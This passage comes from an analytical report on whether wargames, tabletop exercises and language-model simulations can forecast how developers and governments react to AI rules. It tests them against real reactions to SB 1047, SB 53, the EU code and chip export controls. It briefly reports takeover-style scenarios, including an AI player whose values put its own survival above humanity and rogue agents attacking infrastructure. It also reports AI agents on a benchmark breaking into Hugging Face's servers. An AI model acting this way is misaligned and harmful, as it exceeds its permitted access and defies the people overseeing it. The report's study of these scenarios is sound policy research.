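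Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. For forecasting, a model that predicts a government's choices is useful even if it reasons nothing like a minister. But someone has to check its predictions, and there are almost no cases of nuclear war to check them against. Emery reports that people crossed the nuclear threshold in only 2 of 26 games linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1958 and 1972, and no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The human players were much closer to the historical record than Payne's models were, although the scenarios differed and the record is short.

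Developers and governments have already reacted to real AI bills, so simulations of those reactions are easier to check. But a model may recall an old case instead of reasoning about it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A simulated developer might repeat the real developer's objections to a bill even after the drafter had removed the clause that caused them.

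## What simulations of AI races and AI rules have produced

Researchers and AI companies have also run hundreds of games about AI itself. Most simulate a race between developers or the aftermath of a disaster. Very few simulate reactions to a specific rule, and none of those below came with published predictions that could be checked against later events. The results also depend heavily on the game's rules and who played.

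### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu.

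Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate. Each then chooses two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which.
2. All the teams commit to their choices without seeing the others', and may keep some of them secret.
3. The facilitator, who is also the adjudicator, decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for budget and for soft, military and cyber power.
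4. New AI products create problems such as misinformation, which reduce a global stability score unless somebody deals with them.
5. A team that reaches the top of the technology tree can release its system, and a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

The companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, while putting most of their research effort into making AI more capable. Near the end, they either rushed the missing safety work or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, but no team took it.

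Theft of research secrets was also very common. The Chinese company and government effectively acted as one, whereas American companies often deceived their government. Governments mostly reacted to problems caused by AI products already in use. They rarely prioritized auditing the companies, although audits might have exposed the deception.

### How much comes from the rules

These patterns come from the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper with a fourth author. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each listed recurring behaviour, using notes from their own forms as a reminder, and the fourth author led a session in which they grouped the lists into themes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years, so their memories are not independent. They report most frequencies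 in phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games".

Recollections that something never happened are more reliable, because a single exception would have stood out. If 40 teams were offered the delay and none accepted, the 95% interval for how often teams would accept runs from zero to about 9%. That estimate applies only to this game, in which the victory conditions gave companies a reason to be first and players faced no consequences after the last turn.

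The paper links most of its patterns to particular rules, and some of the links are very direct.

| Pattern | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond slowly | A government gets two policy actions every two years, while technology advances faster than the designers originally expected in reality |
| Companies deceive governments | Teams can act in secret |
| Agreements to slow down break down | The facilitator may privately ask each party whether it wants to cheat |
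| American elections disrupt AI policy | A dice roll decides an election every second turn |
| China nationalises companies more easily | The American team must pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or the courts |
| Races end badly | Each team that releases the most advanced AI makes its own safety roll |

The last of these follows from simple arithmetic and can be learned without playing the game. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented number), three releases would all go well only 51% of the time (0.8^3).

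A rule can still describe the world correctly. American presidents face elections every four years, and nationalising a company is probably easier in China. But a finding that follows from such a rule comes from what the designers already believed, and the players add little evidence for it.

Other patterns seem to come from the players. The Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns at the same table, though nobody had told them to work together. Players also portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the paper mentions no rule that would explain this. But most players were American or European and were less comfortable playing Chinese actors. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players may have projected their own concern about safety onto China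 (mirror-imaging).

People who cared about AI safety still neglected it once they had a company's goals. A designer could test how much the goals mattered by running half the games with a victory condition that rewards a safe release by anyone, then comparing how much research effort goes into safety between the two halves.

The published results don't show how a company would react to a training licence. A government team could have proposed one, but Congress exists in the game only as a possible check on that team, so no player would have bargained over the threshold. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing frontier AI. The paper leaves out the games that used it, which were probably the closest to tests of actual rules.

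### Crisis games for national security officials

The research organisation RAND uses games to prepare officials for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. It reasons that the US government will probably make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, so the government should work out its needs beforehand.

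*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Players represent a department's interests but don't have to behave like anyone who has held the post. A facilitator presents a crisis, asks for recommendations, then usually makes the crisis worse. Notetakers record what the players argue about and which capabilities and plans they wish they had.

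In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The researchers ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were mainly analysts.

In all four games, the response depended on who the participants thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a faster way to identify an attacker, along with tougher infrastructure and a response plan.

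*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has built AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

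If the recommendations depend on what participants already believe, a game will predict the government's choice only if its players share the beliefs of the people in office. A researcher could ask participants for their recommendations before and after the game. If few recommendations changed, a questionnaire would have been as useful as the game.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest and most recent set of results, from 26 games about economic and social disruption played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers quickly enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. Because players had already been told to imagine severe disruption, their agreement is better evidence that people consider current safety nets weak than that mass unemployment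 is coming.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the exercise closest to the training licence problem. During a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, a model is causing concern, and the government has publicly funded its developer. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of oversight. In the second turn, a competitor releases a freely downloadable model that is equally capable and has few safety constraints, and the government loses its leverage. An American licence could likewise lose its force if a foreign developer released such a model. However, the designers wrote the competitor into the scenario, so the exercise provides no estimate of how likely such a release is.

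The researchers treat participants' requests for capabilities and plans as ideas for further research and investment. For instance, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance among the proposals from a scenario called Viral Uplift. Smith and colleagues postpone judgements about the best policies until there are enough runs of a scenario to look for trends. That limit is sensible, and it means that these games are not evidence that a policy would work.

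### The AI 2027 exercise and the companies' own

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI begins to improve itself and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The team behind it also runs a tabletop exercise. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one session, describes about a dozen players, including a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the forecast's pace. A dice roll decided the AI's values, which weren't evil but put its own survival above what was right for humanity.

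The exercise can't test the forecast, because the speed of progress is one of its assumptions. Dice rolls also determine whether the AI is dangerous, which is probably the most important uncertainty, so one session reveals little about how such a crisis would usually end. Adler also points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so a peaceful ending might only mean that the player missed a winning move.

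AI companies also run exercises, in which executives can play themselves. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would respond to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

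The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. They expected three obstacles: a Congress that lacked the expertise to act, an economy that relied on building AI infrastructure, and powerful models that anyone could already download. These predictions may be accurate, but a company might also use them to argue against strict rules. The executives are still guessing about Congress, though they know their own companies better than any stand-in could.

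The preparations could also affect what happens. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a catastrophe, and much of the work was educating members of Congress. Someone drafting a training licence should therefore expect developers to have proposals ready when a crisis makes a bill passable. A game that gives the players representing developers an hour to improvise a position would leave out this preparation.

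### Language models and AI policy

Two projects use language models instead of human players. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, compare specific policies, but they simulate the harm from AI and not the reactions of companies or governments. The method works as follows:

1. Start with three short stories about a harm, such as political manipulation, set about five years in the future.
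2. Choose a combination of measures that members of the public have suggested. There are 31 for political manipulation, which gives 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, combinations.
3. Have a language model rewrite the stories as if those measures were in force.
4. Have a model, adjusted to match ratings by the public, score how severe and widespread the harm is in each version.
5. Keep the combinations that score well, mix them to produce new ones, and repeat.

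A combination's total score is F = αM − βC + γD, where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost as judged by a panel of the researchers, and D is public support. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. In the reported results, M is 0.65 times the fall in the harm's severity plus 0.35 times the fall in how widespread it is, both on five-point scales. If a measure lowered severity from 4 to 3 and spread from 4 to 3.5, M would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

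The search chose only a few cheap, popular measures when its goals had equal weight, and many more when reducing harm had priority. Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure the harm people perceive in the stories, not actual harm, and suggest using the method to pick policies for closer study.

For a training licence, the main weakness is that the rewritten stories assume the policy is already in place. A developer that split its training run between subsidiaries would appear only if the model happened to include this. The model might also write a happier story whenever the prompt mentions a new safeguard, even if the safeguard wouldn't work.

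The other project is an open-source prototype in which each company's own model plays that company. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Over three simulated years, each actor chooses up to two actions a year from a menu of seven that includes buying computing power, lobbying and reducing a competitor's influence. Panels of three models check the actions and score the results.

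In dozens of short test runs, the agents tended to gather resources after the American and Chinese governments took more control of AI, and became more open after a breakthrough in safety research. The designers also saw several patterns that had appeared in Intelligence Rising, including unequal power and blocs along national lines. These similarities add little support for the simulation, because it starts the companies with unequal resources and ties each to its home country.

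Having Claude play Anthropic is less realistic than it sounds, because being trained by a company doesn't teach a model what its executives would decide. Claude, GPT and Gemini also made up the panels that scored the players. A better design would have every model play every company, which takes 16 pairings. If Claude behaved the same way whichever company it played, the results would reflect Claude's behaviour rather than Anthropic's. Even with that design, the agents could not show how a developer would react to a licence, because the menu has no option to comply with a rule, move abroad or hold back a release.

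### Checking the games against events

| Simulation | Did it test a specific rule? | Did anyone record predictions? | Can later events check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | No | No, only what happened in 17 games | Roughly, for broad patterns |
| RAND's crisis games | No | No, only issues and proposals | Not the responses, unless a similar crisis occurs |
| AI 2027 exercise | No | The pace of AI progress, as an assumption | The pace, by the end of 2027 |
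| Companies' exercises | Not as far as is known | None in public | Not while the results stay private |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, many | Scores for fictional stories | No, because they measure perceived harm |
| Companies played by their own models | No | No | Not in its present form |

Curi reports that in October 2026 many industry insiders expected a major AI incident within six to 12 months. Their forecast would be better if they had defined "major" and given a probability.

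The Robot Insurgency scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026. No such attack happened then, but this doesn't count against the game, because the attack was its premise. The Intelligence Rising games allow a better comparison with real events, since they ended in July 2024 and several of their patterns concern things that have happened since.

Congress has been about as slow as the American government teams were in the game, but a forecaster who knew that only 2.5% of AI bills become law would have expected that without playing it. The pattern fits the states less well. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers without waiting for a catastrophe, and the game had no state legislatures.

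The facilitators also reported that AI policy suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. This fits their report, but Trump had promised to do so during the campaign, so again a direct forecast would have been easy. The revocation of one domestic order also doesn't test the facilitators' broader claims that such a change damages agreements with other countries and tends to end badly for the world.

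The game's choice of companies is out of date. It gave the leading roles to large technology firms and treated start-ups as outside shocks. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognised that start-ups were producing the most innovative AI, and two years later Curi's report centred on executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. The game also concentrated cyber power in governments and large companies, whereas Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Someone who relied on the game to draft rules in 2022 might have written licensing requirements for the wrong companies and overlooked people who could misuse a model without training one.

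The pattern most relevant to a licence is that companies in the games stressed safety to governments and neglected it internally. Real developers do talk to governments about safety, as Amodei's proposals for legislation show. A game's facilitator can see how a company's team divides its research effort, but outsiders can't see this at a real company. To check whether real developers neglect safety internally, they would have to disclose what they spend on it or let an auditor look.

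## How developers and governments reacted to actual AI rules

Developers and governments have reacted to several real AI rules, so a drafter can check whether a simulation reproduces those reactions before using it on a new rule. The simulation should at least do better than two simple guesses. Guessing that companies oppose binding rules matches only 4 of the 11 company positions collected here. Guessing that each actor will keep its first position matches 10 of 16, but it misses every change of position, which a drafter would most like to foresee.

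### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is probably the closest precedent for the training licence. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), it would have required developers to comply with certain rules before developing a model. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, called a safety and security protocol.

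Google and Meta opposed the California bill early. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta, which lets anyone download its models, argued that developers would stop doing this if they could be held responsible for what other people did with their code.

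Anthropic (2024) bargained instead. In a letter of 23 July, it declined to support the bill as written but promised its support if the legislature made a long list of changes. A committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill in August |
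|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency received some of its powers |
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not changed |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Not changed |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not changed |

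Anthropic now thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it, mainly because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. A simulation of one typical AI company could not have predicted both positions.

Party labels, which helped language models predict votes in the European Parliament, would have been of little use here. Wiener and Newsom are both Democrats, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill. The state senate passed it 32 to 1, and according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the assembly passed it 41 to 9. The industry ran what Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, calls an intense lobbying campaign, and Newsom vetoed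 the bill on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, citing the lessons of SB 1047. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom to ask that California treat developers as compliant if they followed federal or European rules, though the letter did not name the bill. Meta lobbied against the bill. After Newsom signed it on 29 September, OpenAI welcomed it and Meta called it a positive step.

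A simulated Newsom that took his SB 1047 veto message at face value would probably have vetoed SB 53 too, because it also covers only very large models, trained with more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 demanded much less of developers. It requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits. It also allows 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in a July 2024 letter, so on that clause the letter was a better guide to the eventual law than the veto message.

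### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. In February, Google had called the draft a step in the wrong direction, and when it signed, it still warned that the code could slow the spread of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, an option that a simulation limited to "sign" or "refuse"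 would have excluded.

As Google's signing shows, a company can accept a rule without changing its mind about it. For a company that has to comply with the Act anyway, signing may be the easiest way to do so.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The main limit applied only to chips that were very fast and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, the US government dropped the transfer-rate condition, which brought the A800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

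This is the best real example of a company stopping just short of a threshold. Nvidia was obeying the rule as written, so a drafter who had asked only whether it would comply would have correctly predicted that it would, but would have missed the problem.

Nvidia's public position changed more than its conduct. In 2022, it said it expected export controls to have no material effect on its business. By May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the controls a failure. The American government changed course faster. The Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 chip in April 2025, promised in July to grant such licences, and agreed in August to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

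China opposed the controls throughout and responded in several ways:

- December 2022: a complaint to the World Trade Organization
- May 2023: a ban on purchases from the American chipmaker Micron by operators of critical infrastructure
- August 2023: compulsory licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips
- December 2024: a ban on exporting those metals to the United States

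When the H20 became available again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. This reaction was harder to predict than China's hostility to the controls, because a player would have needed to know how much the government valued building up its own chip industry. In three of PolicyCast's simulated runs on the controls, no actor changed its stance, whereas the real American government reversed itself within three months.

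### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

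Meta and xAI both signed, although Meta had refused the European code. The accord is a poor test of a simulation because all six companies signed a promise with no legal force. A simulation in which every company accepted any voluntary pledge would predict all six decisions correctly.

A company could also sign the accord and then do little to comply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which might have made some companies less willing to sign.

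### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within hours, and that Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction. Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

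Governments' statements and actions can differ as much as companies' do. Amodei's plan included cooperating with China on safety. Trump publicly rejected calls for such cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but Amodei credits his White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It was much less strict than readers of Amodei's essays might have expected. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. It would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal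 court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would give no special weight to the department's view and would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

Hashim criticizes the draft and relies partly on campaigners who wanted a stronger one, but he finds its provisions on company security better than the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted the language on state laws was not precise enough, and that the company promised to revise the bill.

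The 2026 draft would have surprised readers of Anthropic's 2024 letters much less. In July 2024, the company asked California to limit enforcement before any harm occurred, and that August it was still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders. It also said that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level. A persona built from those letters could have predicted the draft's main features, while one built from Amodei's recent essays would probably have asked for something tougher. This is one case, chosen in hindsight, but it supports giving a persona the actor's past comments on specific clauses.

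On 30 November, Amodei proposed stronger legislation, including government power to block training or releases and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both spoke out within hours but, according to VandeHei and Allen, had their own priorities. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

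Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He had been slightly more receptive in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some ideas in the leaked draft "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies. He objected then that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The training licence uses the same threshold, so the administration has already objected to one of its terms.

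### The reactions in one table

"Later stance" means an actor's last clear position on the rule, including any statement just after the decision. A dash means the actor had taken no clear public position before deciding.

| Rule | Actor | First stance | Later stance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Google | Against | Against | Lobbied lawmakers |
| SB 1047 | Meta | Against | Against | Lobbied lawmakers |
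| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Against | Against | Spent months in talks with Wiener's staff |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Against as written | Cautiously for | Negotiated amendments |
| SB 1047 | Musk (xAI) | For | For | Made a public statement |
| SB 1047 | Newsom | – | Against | Vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | For | For | Later drafted a federal bill to override it |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Against | For, once signed | Asked Newsom to defer to other rules |
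| SB 53 | Meta | Against | For, once signed | Lobbied against it |
| SB 53 | Newsom | – | For | Signed it |
| EU code | Google | Against the draft | For, with reservations | Signed |
| EU code | Meta | Against the draft | Against | Refused to sign |
| EU code | OpenAI, Anthropic | – | For | Signed |
| EU code | xAI | – | Partly for | Signed one chapter of three |
| Chip controls | Nvidia | Neutral | Against | Sold chips designed to fall outside the limits |
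| Chip controls | US government | For | Relaxed them | Tightened in 2023, allowed H20 sales in 2025 |
| Chip controls | China | Against | Against | Restricted Micron and metal exports |
| White House accord | Six companies | – | For | Signed a voluntary pledge |
| 2026 federal proposals | OpenAI | For | For | Published ideas of its own |
| 2026 federal proposals | Google DeepMind | For | For | Endorsed a global pact |
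| 2026 federal proposals | Sacks | Against as written | Against | Criticised them publicly |

The guess that companies oppose binding rules applies to 11 rows. It doesn't cover governments, the voluntary code and accord, or Anthropic's view of its own proposals. The guess that each actor repeats its first stance applies to the 16 rows with a first stance to repeat.

| Guess | Rows | Right | Wrong |
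|---|---|---|---|
| Companies oppose binding rules | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Each actor repeats its first stance | The same 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Each actor repeats its first stance | All 16 | 10 | 6 |

Repetition looks better, but the evidence is weak. In five of the 11 shared rows, only one of the two guesses was right, and repetition was right in four of them. If the guesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 38% of the time.

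The scores also depend on how one codes the 2026 statements. A company gives up little by agreeing that AI should slow down, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind was responding to a final bill. Without those two rows, the guesses score 4 and 5 out of 9. Counting Anthropic's attempt to override SB 53 as a change of mind would lower repetition's score on all the rows from 10 to 9.

Several of the correct predictions that an actor would repeat its earlier position were also easy. For example, OpenAI's two positions on SB 1047 were less than six weeks apart. Actors haven't yet taken positions on an unpublished rule, so its drafter would have to use their positions on an earlier one. Using positions on SB 1047 to predict positions on SB 53 works for three of four actors. Anthropic supported both bills, and OpenAI and Meta initially opposed both, but Newsom changed his position.

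### What the simple guesses missed

Both guesses about Anthropic's position on SB 1047 were wrong because the bill changed. Anthropic had said in its July letter which amendments mattered, so a forecaster with the letter and the committee's changes could have predicted the shift. But Anthropic also warned that it might not support the bill if it got only some of what it wanted, so the forecaster would still have needed to put the probability of that shift well below 100%. The training licence includes identity checks on data-centre customers, a provision Anthropic wanted removed in 2024, so a simulated Anthropic should object to that clause even if it likes the rest.

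Amendments explain less about OpenAI's positions, since it opposed SB 1047 even after the bill was amended. The level of government making the rule seems to explain more. OpenAI opposed two state bills and favoured federal action, and when it welcomed SB 53, it praised the bill for moving towards harmony with federal rules. This pattern fits all of OpenAI's positions on American rules in the table, but it is easy to fit a pattern to a handful of past cases, so the next state bill will be a better test.

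Rivalry between companies helps explain why some of them support binding rules. In August 2024, Anthropic said one benefit of SB 1047 was that it would require every covered developer to have a safety protocol, since some still had none. Anthropic already had one, so the requirement would have burdened it less than it burdened those competitors. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, his company's rival, opposed it. Neither fact proves a motive, but a persona should include how much a rule would burden both the company and its competitors.

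The change of administration in 2025 affected the chip controls. Trump's officials first tightened the rule on Nvidia's H20 chip and then relaxed it. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed to know not only who had won the election but also how trade negotiations with China were going and what Nvidia was offering the White House in private.

Information about private bargaining is the hardest to get. OpenAI mentions several months of talks with Wiener's staff before its first public position on SB 1047, and Anthropic's federal draft became public only through a leak. A simulation built from public documents will tend to reproduce companies' public positions, even when the drafter wants to know what companies will ask for in private.

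### Threats to leave

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would drive companies away, which a drafter of the training licence might also fear. OpenAI warned in a letter that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians.

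The veto means nobody can check these predictions, but companies have failed to follow through on similar threats. Wiener recalled people in the industry saying that everyone would leave if California passed its 2018 privacy law, but they stayed after it passed. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI signed the code of practice two years later.

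Developers withhold products more often than they relocate. Lofgren's own example was Meta, which had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. A simulation should therefore let developers withhold products, and drafters should be suspicious if simulated companies relocate often. But none of these rules required a licence to train a model, so reactions to them are weak evidence of how companies would react to a licensing requirement.

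### Forecasts made beforehand

Nobody is known to have published probabilities in advance for how each developer would react to any of these rules. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold bet on whether SB 1047 would become law, which covered Newsom's decision but not the companies' reactions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

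Most of the recorded predictions were warnings about what would happen if SB 1047 passed. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if it became law, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open models are now Chinese anyway. If he had signed it, many people would have taken the same result as proof that Stoica was right.

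## How a simulation can mislead even when its players are good

A simulation of SB 1047 could have had a perfect stand-in for every company and politician and still gone wrong. The stand-ins would not have known what OpenAI was telling the bill's sponsor in private, and they could have made only the moves the designer allowed. An adjudicator would also have had to decide what each move achieved, and those rulings can badly distort a game. When AI adjudicators set the odds by their own judgement and then ruled on the same moves again, about 15% of the outcomes changed. Most of these faults have remedies, but they often require information the designer doesn't have.

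### Private information

A developer's reaction to a training licence depends on its unreleased models, finances and back-channel talks, but a briefing written from public sources contains little about them. The public record can also mislead. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) notes that foreign policy actors deliberately misrepresent their aims and actions. A developer bargaining over a licence has reason to do the same. It might announce that it can't prepare its shutdown plans in time when it has already written them, and a persona built from its announcements would repeat the false claim.

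When a developer may have a secret, the designer can run the game both with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 25% chance that the developer has a finished model in reserve and needs no large training run for a year. If the developer relocates in 5% of games where its player is briefed on the reserve model and 40% of games where it isn't, the forecast chance of relocation is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 31%. The gap between 5% and 40% is more useful than the average, because it shows the drafter which fact to look for.

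Covering every combination of five such secrets would take 32 versions of the game, and the designer can vary only the secrets somebody has thought of. The developer could fill in its own confidential briefing, but it would have reason to exaggerate the costs.

### Menus that suggest the answer

Crisis Response Journal describes a RAND Europe wargame about AI in healthcare in which players acted as policymakers choosing between strict, moderate and minimal regulation. Those options differ only in how much to regulate, so a player who would leave the tools alone and make hospitals liable for errors has no obvious choice. The middle option may also attract people because it is in the middle. In a game about where to set a licence threshold, 10^25 operations looks like the compromise when the options are 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, but 10^26 does when they are 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27.

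Language models are sensitive to smaller changes than that. In PolicyCast, naming an action made agents several times more likely to adopt it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of models playing AI development races, found that presenting the same game in a different but equivalent form could change the models' later moves.

Having a model design the game doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), models turned descriptions of games into formal versions that a computer could run. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed an automatic check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The models tended to add features that the descriptions didn't support, and for open-ended situations, most left out things that should have been included. A licence game designed this way might run without errors but leave out cloud providers.

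One remedy is to have a supporter and an opponent of the bill each write a menu, then see whether the results agree. Free-text moves avoid the menu but give more power to whoever interprets them.

### The adjudicator's beliefs

Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the working group on wargame validity, calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls what everyone else sees. If a developer moves its training abroad, the adjudicator decides whether the developer can still buy chips and how many engineers follow. An adjudicator who thinks relocation is easy will produce a game in which developers' threats to relocate succeed.

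Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much adjudication can change. The test used 378 actions from nine scripted games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls the same and compared four ways of setting the target:

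- rigid: a formula sets it
- semi-rigid: a language model may adjust the formula's result and must give reasons
- free: a language model sets it alone
- panel: four language models each set it freely, and the median counts

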